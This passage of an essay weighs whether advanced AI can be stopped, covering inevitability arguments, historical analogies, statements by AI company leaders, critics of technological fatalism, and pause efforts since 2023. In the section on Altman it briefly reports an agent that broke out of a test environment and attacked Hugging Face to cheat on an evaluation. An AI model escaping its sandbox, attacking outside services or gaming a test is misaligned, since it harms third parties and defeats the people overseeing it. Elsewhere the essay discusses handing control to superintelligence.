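Barnett and colleagues also give a modern example. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. This short gap is good evidence that somebody will quickly use computing power once it exists, but weaker evidence that the computing power had to exist by 2020, since that depended on what Nvidia's customers had chosen to buy.

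In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply, Luke Drago adds other choices that led to GPT-4. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind it, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with wealthy donors who expected no return. Drago, who co-founded an AI start-up, concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. The difference could easily have been only a few years, because other laboratories were also training language models, but even that would be a real effect.

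### Aztecs, Incas and wheels

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigated farms, cities laid out on grids, currency, monumental buildings, tax officials and professional soldiers. This is their most interesting evidence, because neither side could have copied the other.

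Drago answers with the example of the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small toys but built no carts, although they laid wide, straight roads. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry packs. That may have been sensible, since llamas are small and the Andes are steep. Still, Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they adopted the wheelbarrow in the Middle Ages, which suggests that simple, useful things can go unmade for a long time.

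The order of inventions is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain, because they claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". The Maya wrote books but had almost no metal for most of their history. The Incas made bronze tools and governed millions of people without writing, keeping their accounts on knotted cords. In Mesopotamia, bronze and writing appeared within a few centuries of each other. The civilizations did converge on farming, cities and kings, but over thousands of years and with large gaps. By 1519 Europeans had steel, cannon and ocean-going ships, all of which the peoples of the Americas lacked. Such loose convergence is little evidence about whether a treaty could delay an invention for fifty years.

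### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to hold back because coal, gas and dams produce electricity about as cheaply. Human cloning seems to them a genuine counterexample, but they say its benefits would take decades to appear and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to stop them.

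The condition about substitutes is sensible and fits the record of past restraint. The weapons example is more mixed than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though dozens could build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. The nuclear record shows that rivals may refuse to give up a decisive technology altogether, but that agreements, pressure and alliances can keep most countries from getting it. How reassuring this is depends on whether AI is dangerous even when only a few actors have it, or only when many do.

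Their other cases are attempts to stop a working technology from spreading. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. A finished AI model is a file, as easy to carry across a border as a drawing or a program, so these cases are good precedents for how hard it would be to recall one. But training a new frontier model takes a building full of chips and a very large supply of electricity, so they are a poor guide to whether such training could be limited.

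Drago's deeper complaint is that nobody could ever prove the theory wrong, because the only test of whether a technology's advantages were decisive is whether people held it back. Barnett and colleagues could avoid this by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive. They come close when they write that any nation that refuses AI will "quickly fall far behind", but this describes one nation refusing alone, not an agreement among the leading ones.

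People can also create substitutes. Drago's example is renewable energy, which could not compete with coal until governments subsidized it for decades and engineers brought the cost down. (He says renewables supply close to half of the world's electricity, but the share is nearer a third.) He wants investors to give similar support to AI that helps workers, before AI that replaces workers takes over the market.

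### How much does the last human cost?

Whether that could work depends on step 5, the weakest step in the argument. Barnett and colleagues illustrate step 5 with the example of cleaning a dirty room. A worker with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Their comparison leaves out the options between a vacuum cleaner and full automation. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and takes an hour per room, and a robot does the same work in the same time for $2. If one person supervises 60 robots at the cleaner's wage, that adds 33 cents per room, for a total of $2.33. Customers get 98% of the saving from full automation, and one person keeps a job while 59 lose theirs. A law requiring the supervisor would raise the price by 17%, a cost that many regulated industries bear.

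In other work, keeping the last human in the process slows it greatly. If an AI system finishes a task in one minute and a person takes ten minutes to check it, removing the person makes the work eleven times faster. Armies, financial traders and AI laboratories would find that speedup very hard to refuse. The argument for inevitability is therefore strong where speed decides who wins and much weaker for cleaning, teaching or medicine, though Barnett and colleagues apply it to "virtually every job".

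They grant that people can delay full automation, but argue that people should speed it up because it would bring abundance and cures for disease. But if a start-up can speed up automation, other people can presumably delay it. That delay could last for generations if people maintained it, and it would matter if it gave them time to change how the technology arrives.

The essay ends with an invitation to "help accelerate the inevitable" by joining the company as a software engineer. Drago writes that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. That goes too far, because someone who is sure that a railroad is coming may still want to own it. Drago also argued that talented people could change AI's direction by working on something else, since AI depended on so few people that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. That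 argument is weaker now that AI systems write much of the code at the leading laboratories, because each engineer's refusal matters less.

*human agency at stake*, a later critique in the same debate, accepts the conclusion that automation is inevitable but denies that automation is what threatens human agency.

### What Altman and Amodei have argued

Sam Altman's 2021 essay called the coming change unstoppable, but most of it concerned what governments should do about it. In the opening, which Lifeboat's *Moore's Law for Everything* reproduces, he warned that unless policy adapted, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He proposed taxing companies and land and sharing out the proceeds.

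Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* explained more fully how progress would continue. "The takeoff has started," he wrote. AI was already making AI researchers more productive, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement. He said profits from AI were paying for more data centers, and robots might one day build other robots and the factories that make their chips. This is the trend argument with feedback loops added to explain why the trend would continue. He also expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and this year's mathematical proofs have shown he was right.

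The loops run at very different speeds, and Altman gives no figures for them. If a million robots could build another million in a year, and the total kept doubling at that rate, there would be a billion in ten years. If each doubling took five years, reaching a billion would take fifty. The data center loop also depends on customers, lenders and local officials, any of whom can refuse. Altman expects the whole process to feel gradual, like "one smooth curve", to people living through it.

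A gradual Singularity is hard to date. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman declared in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that Elon Musk agreed. Shortly before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, answered that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman is using a looser definition than Vinge's, under which people can be in the Singularity and still follow what is happening, so his claim does not imply that it is too late to stop anything.

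Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, addressed the question of stopping directly. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He gives four reasons:

- The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power.
- A company that holds back only leaves the work to competitors, who will finish it almost as soon.
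- If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.
- Nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with those countries, and the prize is too valuable for them to give up voluntarily.

Amodei thinks the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or even from the control of fire. The method for building it may be simple, but the chips needed to train a frontier model are among the hardest products to manufacture, and his proposal relies on that difficulty. He wants democracies to deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, which would slow those countries by a few years and let the democracies use that lead to build AI more carefully.

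This is hard to reconcile with his claim about enforcement. In a footnote he writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". Governments that can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival have part of what they would need to verify a mutual limit. They would also need the rival to admit inspectors to its existing data centers, and export controls give the rival a reason to build a chip industry that nobody else can monitor. Amodei may be right that China would refuse, but he treats a reason to expect difficult negotiations as a reason to expect no agreement at all.

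He also reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls because there is so much money in AI. He is predicting what people will choose. He does not think everything about AI is fixed, and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The belief that nobody will agree to slow down could also be self-fulfilling.

### Interested parties

Altman and Amodei run companies that would lose a great deal if governments stopped AI, so it is convenient for them to believe that somebody else would build it anyway. Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that such leaders call the technology potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful.

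The claim that AI cannot be stopped may be true even if the people making it have an interest in it. Their interests affect how much their word counts as evidence, but not whether their arguments are sound. Suppose an executive would call AI unstoppable 90% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that only to 53% on hearing the executive make it. The arguments about chips, rivals and enforcement deserve the same scrutiny whoever makes them, and Vinge, who had no AI company to defend, made most of them in 1993.

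Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligence to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, adding that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". His claim is more credible because he doesn't want this outcome, though people who have joined a race may also find it easier to think that they have no choice.

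### Whether AI arrives and whether it takes over

By late 2026 the leaders were arguing less about whether superintelligence would arrive than about who would be in charge afterwards. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He said people held this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his listeners to reject that view. In November Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own opinion and not OpenAI's.

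A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Musk repeated his expectation that people will end up like "pet Labradors". Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Castro also reports that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

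*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that both men had already urged world leaders in September to cooperate on governing AI. In his November reply, Amodei added that companies might need to slow or stop using AI in some circumstances, for instance if it was building its own successors without enough human supervision. This is narrower than stopping the technology, but his argument from January applies to it too. If rivals overtake a company that holds back, they will also overtake one that keeps human supervision after they have dropped it. Amodei needs either a rule that binds the rivals or some reason to think that supervision would slow a company only slightly.

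In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued on December 4 that the companies have no such plan. He thinks every proposal for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge is either unstable or worse than a handover, and the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Unless someone finds a stable way for people to control a much more intelligent system, a leader who calls superintelligence inevitable and a handover unacceptable will have to give up one of those positions.

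## 1976 to 2026: the charge that inevitability claims are fatalism

The employee who told Teslo that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop" worked for one of the companies trying to build it. Joseph Weizenbaum objected to this way of talking in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was a computer scientist at MIT who had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. His family had fled Nazi Germany in 1936, according to an essay by Nicholas Carr. Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He argued that people who believe it stop feeling responsible for what they do, even though they are still the ones doing it.

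One of Weizenbaum's examples was speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was paying several laboratories to develop. He thought it would solve no pressing human problem and would make telephone calls much easier to monitor, so he wanted researchers to leave it alone. Kurzweil was among those who developed it, and selling the software helped convince him that only the repeal of capitalism could stop such progress. People who cannot use a keyboard now use speech recognition for dictation, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency uses it to search recorded calls. Weizenbaum foresaw the danger better than the benefits. His point about responsibility holds even if his colleagues' refusal would have changed little, because researchers are responsible for the work they do even when someone else would have done it in their place.

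Weizenbaum also denied that postwar America had needed computers. He argued that banks, armies and government offices could have handled their growing workloads in other ways, but once they had reorganized themselves around the computer, they could not do without it. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to the book, stresses his distinction between deciding, which a program can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgment. A review of the book in the SAILDART (1976) archive, apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, criticizes Weizenbaum for making extreme statements and later contradicting them.

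### Drift and moderate determinism

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner took the feeling that machines are out of control more seriously, and explained it without supposing that machines have a will. A country that adopts the car must also supply roads, fuel, mechanics and traffic police, and each of these creates jobs and habits that depend on the car. Organizations then adjust their goals to suit the equipment they own, which Winner called reverse adaptation. The result is drift, a series of large changes that nobody intended. Weizenbaum was right that there are always actors, but on Winner's account there may be thousands, each responding sensibly to the others and none able to choose the outcome. Winner proposed that people should sometimes disconnect a system for a while to learn what they have come to depend on.

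Ten years earlier, the economist Robert Heilbroner had defended a moderate determinism in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). Marx had written that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists, and Heilbroner thought this was partly right. He argued that the evidence suggests technology follows a sequence, since inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, they seldom leap far ahead of their time, and experts can roughly foresee the next steps. He also argued that machines shape the society that uses them, since a factory needs a certain kind of workforce and supervisors.

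But Heilbroner added that technology advances only where a society rewards inventors, and in the directions it rewards. He concluded that technological determinism is a problem specific to a period when capitalism has released technical change but the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. So a technology can be practically unstoppable in one century and governable in the next. The founders of Mechanize repeated much of his evidence in 2025 but left out his conclusion.

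### Predestination, purpose and "inevitabilism"

Critics also attacked the Singularity, a more ambitious claim of inevitability. In "One-Half of a Manifesto" (2000), the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier rejected the beliefs that people are best understood as computers and that better computers will soon overwhelm them. He objected that only hardware was improving exponentially, while software was getting slower and more bloated. That objection is much weaker now that AI systems write a good deal of software. Lanier also accused believers of sharing "a doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies, a criticism that doesn't depend on how good software is.

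The philosopher John Gray made a similar objection in *On the Road to Immortality*, a review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books in November 2011. Darwin's theory has no place for purpose, because natural selection has no goal, but Gray found that Kurzweil adds one. Kurzweil says that evolution aims at greater order, equates greater order with progress, and makes furthering that progress the purpose of human life. Someone who accepts all three claims will think resisting the Singularity is wrong as well as futile. Gray compared Kurzweil's view to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's belief that the universe is evolving toward a single self-aware being.

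Gray wrote that "one can reasonably remain agnostic" about the science. His criticism therefore does not refute Kurzweil's more ordinary argument that companies will keep improving computers because customers will keep paying for better ones.

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, used the name "inevitabilism" for the belief that sensors and data collection will spread everywhere by themselves. Between 2012 and 2015 she interviewed 52 data scientists and other specialists from 19 companies, and nearly all of them regarded talk of inevitability as a Trojan horse for economic aims. People who agree to talk to a critic may not be typical of their industry, but these insiders were doubting a claim that helped their own employers.

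### Two recent studies of the argument

Fisher and Severini examined published arguments about whether AI will transform society and sorted the writers into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much certainty its members claim. The two sides disagree on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether people could tell, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles it meets. Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute is more about philosophy and history than technology. They cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and said he was "mildly depressed".

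Their most interesting finding is that Bostrom may have brought back assumptions he had set aside. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he avoided Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31% of the people polled replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Those attendees had probably absorbed the Singularity literature already.

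Some questions that looked philosophical in January 2025 have since become partly technical. One skeptical argument, which Fisher and Severini take from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that systems trained on human behavior will not outperform humans. This year's mathematical proofs are strong evidence against it. It is still just as unclear how far ahead anyone can forecast.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked more closely at company rhetoric by comparing two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's has about 1,000 words and reads like a prophecy, while Amodei's has about 10,000 and reads like a scientific assessment. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

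- The writer keeps his distance from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei objects to leaders who talk like prophets before forecasting a doubled human lifespan.
- He presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" in two sentences, and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
- He admits risks without letting them alter the forecast.
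- He describes a future that people can reach only through companies like his, without mentioning revenue or investors.

Barkett argues that two rivals would not write so similarly unless their position pushed them to. Two essays are not enough to show that, and Barkett grants that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. If admissions of risk are treated as one more persuasive technique, almost nothing an executive writes could count against the theory. Barkett sensibly proposes testing whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei seems to pass this test in part. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments, and his main guess is that progress in biology will speed up tenfold, though he is willing to entertain far more.

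Critics since Weizenbaum have made four complaints about the claim that AI cannot be stopped: it is false, it helps make itself true, it serves those who make it, and it discourages everyone else from acting. The first two conflict, since a prediction that makes itself true is not false in the end. O'Sullivan makes both in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema magazine. They are consistent only if he means that superintelligence is not inevitable but may come because people believe it will.

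### Whether it is false

If the claim means that AI will advance whatever anyone does, it fails for the same reason as the idle argument. Most people who make it mean something weaker, and Fisher and Severini's three questions help show how confident they can be. A strong transformationalist needs a favorable answer to all three. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 73% sure of all three. That probability is high for such an important event, but far too low to call the event inevitable.

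Critics also have evidence that people reverse course. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) gives the example of smartphones, which came to seem a fact of life over about fifteen years. American school districts began to ban them as evidence grew that phones were harming teenagers. This shows that an institution can refuse a technology that everyone around it uses. But it is a fairly easy case, because a school that bans phones loses nothing to a school that allows them, and the pupils get their phones back in the afternoon. Eisikovits concedes that the argument from rivalry "has real purchase" in national security.

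Some critics have argued instead that the technology would not work. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that talk of human-level AI gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability". It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce such a system. That evidence looks dated after the progress of 2026. Critics can argue that people could stop AI without claiming that AI is unimpressive, and they weaken their case by tying the two claims together.

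### Whether believing it makes it true

The sociologist Robert Merton, whose work on multiple discovery the replaceability argument draws on, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money.

O'Sullivan describes how this could happen with AI. Investors put in money because superintelligence seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments hold back from regulating for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose money and people. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The chip industry's roadmaps were self-fulfilling in a somewhat similar way.

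But belief can push an outcome along without securing it. Suppose there would be a 20% chance of superintelligence within twenty years if nobody expected it, and that every ten points of confidence among investors add five points to the chance. If they believe with confidence b, the actual chance is

0.2 + 0.5b.

Investors who are 90% confident raise the chance to 65%, so their belief makes a big difference but is still much too high. Their confidence would be accurate only at 40%. A bank run is different because the feedback is strong enough to produce two stable outcomes, one where everyone trusts the bank and one where nobody does.

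A race between governments can have two stable outcomes as well. In the assurance game described earlier, a government should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to stop. If both governments put the likelihood at 60%, both stop. If speeches and articles persuade them that it is 30%, both race, and the people who said nobody would stop turn out to be right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference. So this complaint is most serious when governments fear the technology, and it has little force when they only want to win.

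Many confident predictions about AI have failed to fulfill themselves. O'Sullivan notes that since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the date has kept slipping. He thinks this helps companies that want money now and accountability later, but it also means that decades of confident belief did not produce human-level AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which, according to the AI Now Institute, promised broad advances in AI and failed to meet its own goals. Belief and money seem to have worked in the 2020s because the methods and chips were by then good enough.

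A prophecy can also keep itself from coming true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that expecting a technological singularity could cause a social upheaval before any such machine exists, as people organize against it. Bill Joy's essay was a small example, since Kurzweil's forecast had alarmed him. But the AI Now Institute thinks that people who warn loudly of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because they advertise how powerful the technology could be.

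### Who benefits

O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how investors gain from such claims. Ordinary hype lasts until customers try the product, but "deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilization at some vague future date, and it can keep attracting money for years because nobody can check those promises now. This describes some company statements well, but not Vinge's or Kurzweil's forecasts, which included dates.

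As with Altman and Amodei, having a motive for the claim doesn't make it wrong. Tobacco companies had a motive for denying that smoking causes cancer, but it took studies of smokers to prove them wrong. A government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty needs to know both whether human-level AI is coming and who benefits from the belief that it is, so O'Sullivan is wrong to write that the second question is the fundamental one and the first is not.

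Accusations about motive also come from every side. In 2023 Andreessen called some of the executives who warned of AI's dangers "self-interested opportunists" who hoped regulation would protect them from new competitors. A motive alone can't refute a claim, so neither his accusation nor O'Sullivan's shows that the warnings or the promises are false.

Motives are more useful as a guide to what a speaker may have left out. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that people will not organize themselves to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centers because advanced AI has the best chance of solving it. He left out the possibility that the AI arrives too late, or that it recommends what scientists already recommend and people still don't do it. Similarly, "AI is coming" does not imply "our company should build it with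 few restrictions", because even if nobody could stop the technology, governments could still decide who may build it, how fast, and who pays for the damage.

### Whether it discourages people

Weizenbaum's tranquilizer is a psychological claim, and experiments can test part of it. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) asked whether people start to like an outcome when they learn that it is likely. In the week before the November 2000 presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey quoted one of five forecasts from a supposed panel of experts, ranging from an eight-point Gore victory to an eight-point Bush victory. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable a win by each candidate would be.

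Republicans rated Bush lower when he seemed likely to lose (the "sour grapes" of the title) and Gore higher when he seemed likely to win (the "sweet lemons"). Democrats also rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose, and showed a weaker tendency to rate Bush higher when he seemed likely to win. The published test statistic for that last result does not match the published significance level, so one of them must be wrong. People who supported neither party showed no clear change.

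In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a rise or a cut in tuition fees. Students rated a very large change as more desirable the more likely it was, even if it was a rise, but likelihood made no difference when the change was very small. The stated chances had a fairly weak effect on what students believed. In a separate group of 183 students, changing the stated chance from 20% to 80% raised the average belief that the change would happen only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale.

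People also adjust their attitudes when a change takes effect. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, that compared attitudes just before and just after a change began. San Franciscans became more favorable toward a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians toward a ban on smoking in certain places, and Americans toward Donald Trump's presidency. Most of them had known for weeks or months what was coming, so this shift was in addition to any adjustment they had made beforehand.

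If people treat AI the same way, hearing that it is unstoppable should make those who care about it somewhat more comfortable with it. It could also lower their opinion of the alternatives. Someone who wants a treaty, and hears repeatedly that a treaty is impossible, may decide that it was never a good idea. But neither paper tested attitudes to AI, and people can like an outcome a little more and still fight it. Kay and colleagues note that people sometimes rebel, and that more research is needed to find the limits of rationalization.

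Psychologists call the opposite response reactance, in which people value a freedom more because somebody threatens to take it away. Jedlička expects reactance to drive some of the resistance to AI. Experiments suggest that people tend to accept restrictions that look final and resist those they might still escape. The word "inevitable" would then matter politically, because it presents a change as final.

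O'Sullivan makes a stronger claim, that the story of superintelligence produces "learned helplessness". The term comes from experiments in the 1960s in which dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. The dogs learned this from experience, and nobody has shown that reading an essay by Sam Altman has a similar effect. Americans also do not seem to have become calmer. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, years in which they heard a great deal about how unstoppable it was. They might have been even more worried without such talk, and worried people can still feel helpless, but any calming effect has not been very strong.

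### The defense

Vinge and Kurzweil can argue that their forecasts don't deny people a choice, just as a demographer who predicts falling birth rates is not telling couples that they cannot have another child. Neither of them told people to do nothing, as a fatalist might. Vinge wanted to influence the conditions under which the Singularity would begin. In October 2005, a few weeks after *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Kurzweil and Joy protested in The New York Times against the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. They called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against dangerous viruses.

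This defense works well for an observer but less well for a participant. A demographer's own family hardly affects the national birth rate, whereas the head of a leading AI company who predicts that nobody will stop is partly predicting his own behavior. He can't treat that behavior as a fixed fact, like the melting point of silicon, because it depends on what he decides. He may answer that his rivals would carry on without him, which is a serious argument, but only about what they would do. Weizenbaum's criticism applies to the engineer or executive who uses a forecast to avoid making a decision, and much less to Vinge, who was writing about other people's laboratories.

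### The opposite mistake

Critics of inevitability sometimes write as if choosing a different future were enough to bring it about. O'Sullivan is right that different choices about funding and attention "would produce different futures", but no single person or body makes those choices. He suggests that citizens' assemblies could rule on whether a city uses facial recognition. They could, because the city controls its own police, but their authority would not extend to what a laboratory in another country trains. He gives one sentence to international agreements on the most dangerous research, although most of the difficulty lies there. He also grants that further technological change is inevitable, even though its direction is not, which is closer to Heilbroner's view than the rest of the essay suggests.

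Sincere and widely shared intentions have failed before. In 1139 a church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, but European armies kept using them for centuries. By 1936 the main naval powers had agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first getting the crew and passengers to safety. To obey the rule, a submarine usually had to surface, where an armed merchant ship could sink it. The United States had supported the rule, and had gone to war in 1917 largely because German submarines were sinking ships without warning. Yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

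## 2023 to 2026: attempts to slow or ban advanced AI

As of December 2026, no government has accepted a limit on how powerful an AI system may become, although people have been asking for one since 2023. By contrast, the navies that broke the submarine rule had signed it. Some people have asked for a delay, which makes the work happen later. Others have asked for a conditional pause, which stops the work until somebody meets a stated condition, such as showing that the system is safe, or for a permanent prohibition, which has no end date. The claim that AI cannot be stopped could therefore be true of a permanent prohibition but false of a delay.

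| Date | Request or promise | What it would do | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Delay of at least six months | None |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's promise to pause | Conditional pause of its own work | Bad publicity |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional pause | None |
| September 2026 | Company leaders' support for a slower pace | Delay | Bad publicity |
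| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent prohibition, plus a conditional pause | Prison or dissolution, if Congress passes it |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Audits, with no slowing | Bad publicity |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Testing and alerts, with no slowing | Bad publicity |
| November 2026 | UN Secretary-General's appeal | A global framework that nobody has written yet | None |

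### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the pause letter two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk.

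No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI, whose work had alarmed the signers, may therefore have done roughly what they wanted, though for its own reasons.

The moratorium's failure is weak evidence that AI cannot be stopped, because the signers had no power over the laboratories and no government tried to impose a pause. Some people in the industry also saw no use for the time a pause would have given them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares slowing down to study the dangers of those models to trying to learn human psychology from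 experiments on bacteria.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to slowing down. Bareis and colleagues object that such warnings distract regulators from present harms, such as the power of a few large companies. But a single law can address both present harms and extinction risk. California's SB 1047, which the center helped draft, would have required safety tests and made developers liable for some of the damage their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

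The institute's second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but did not seek to restrict existing systems. The ban was to be "not lifted before" there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. In a poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all.

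The signers called for a prohibition, but their two conditions make it a conditional pause. They did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, so the pause could last forever or end as soon as a friendly government declared that there was one.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy contained a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

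Of the events since 2023, this one best supports the competition argument. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, yet they gave up a promise to stop because rivals had not made the same one. In November, the Center for AI Safety cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web covered the statement in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO".

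But Kaplan's reason applies to a company acting alone. If he meant it, a rule that also bound OpenAI and Google would have removed his objection. His explanation therefore supports the claim that voluntary restraint by one firm is fragile, but it provides very little evidence about restraint required by law.

### The September calls for a slowdown

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei, who in January had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, published his essay on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

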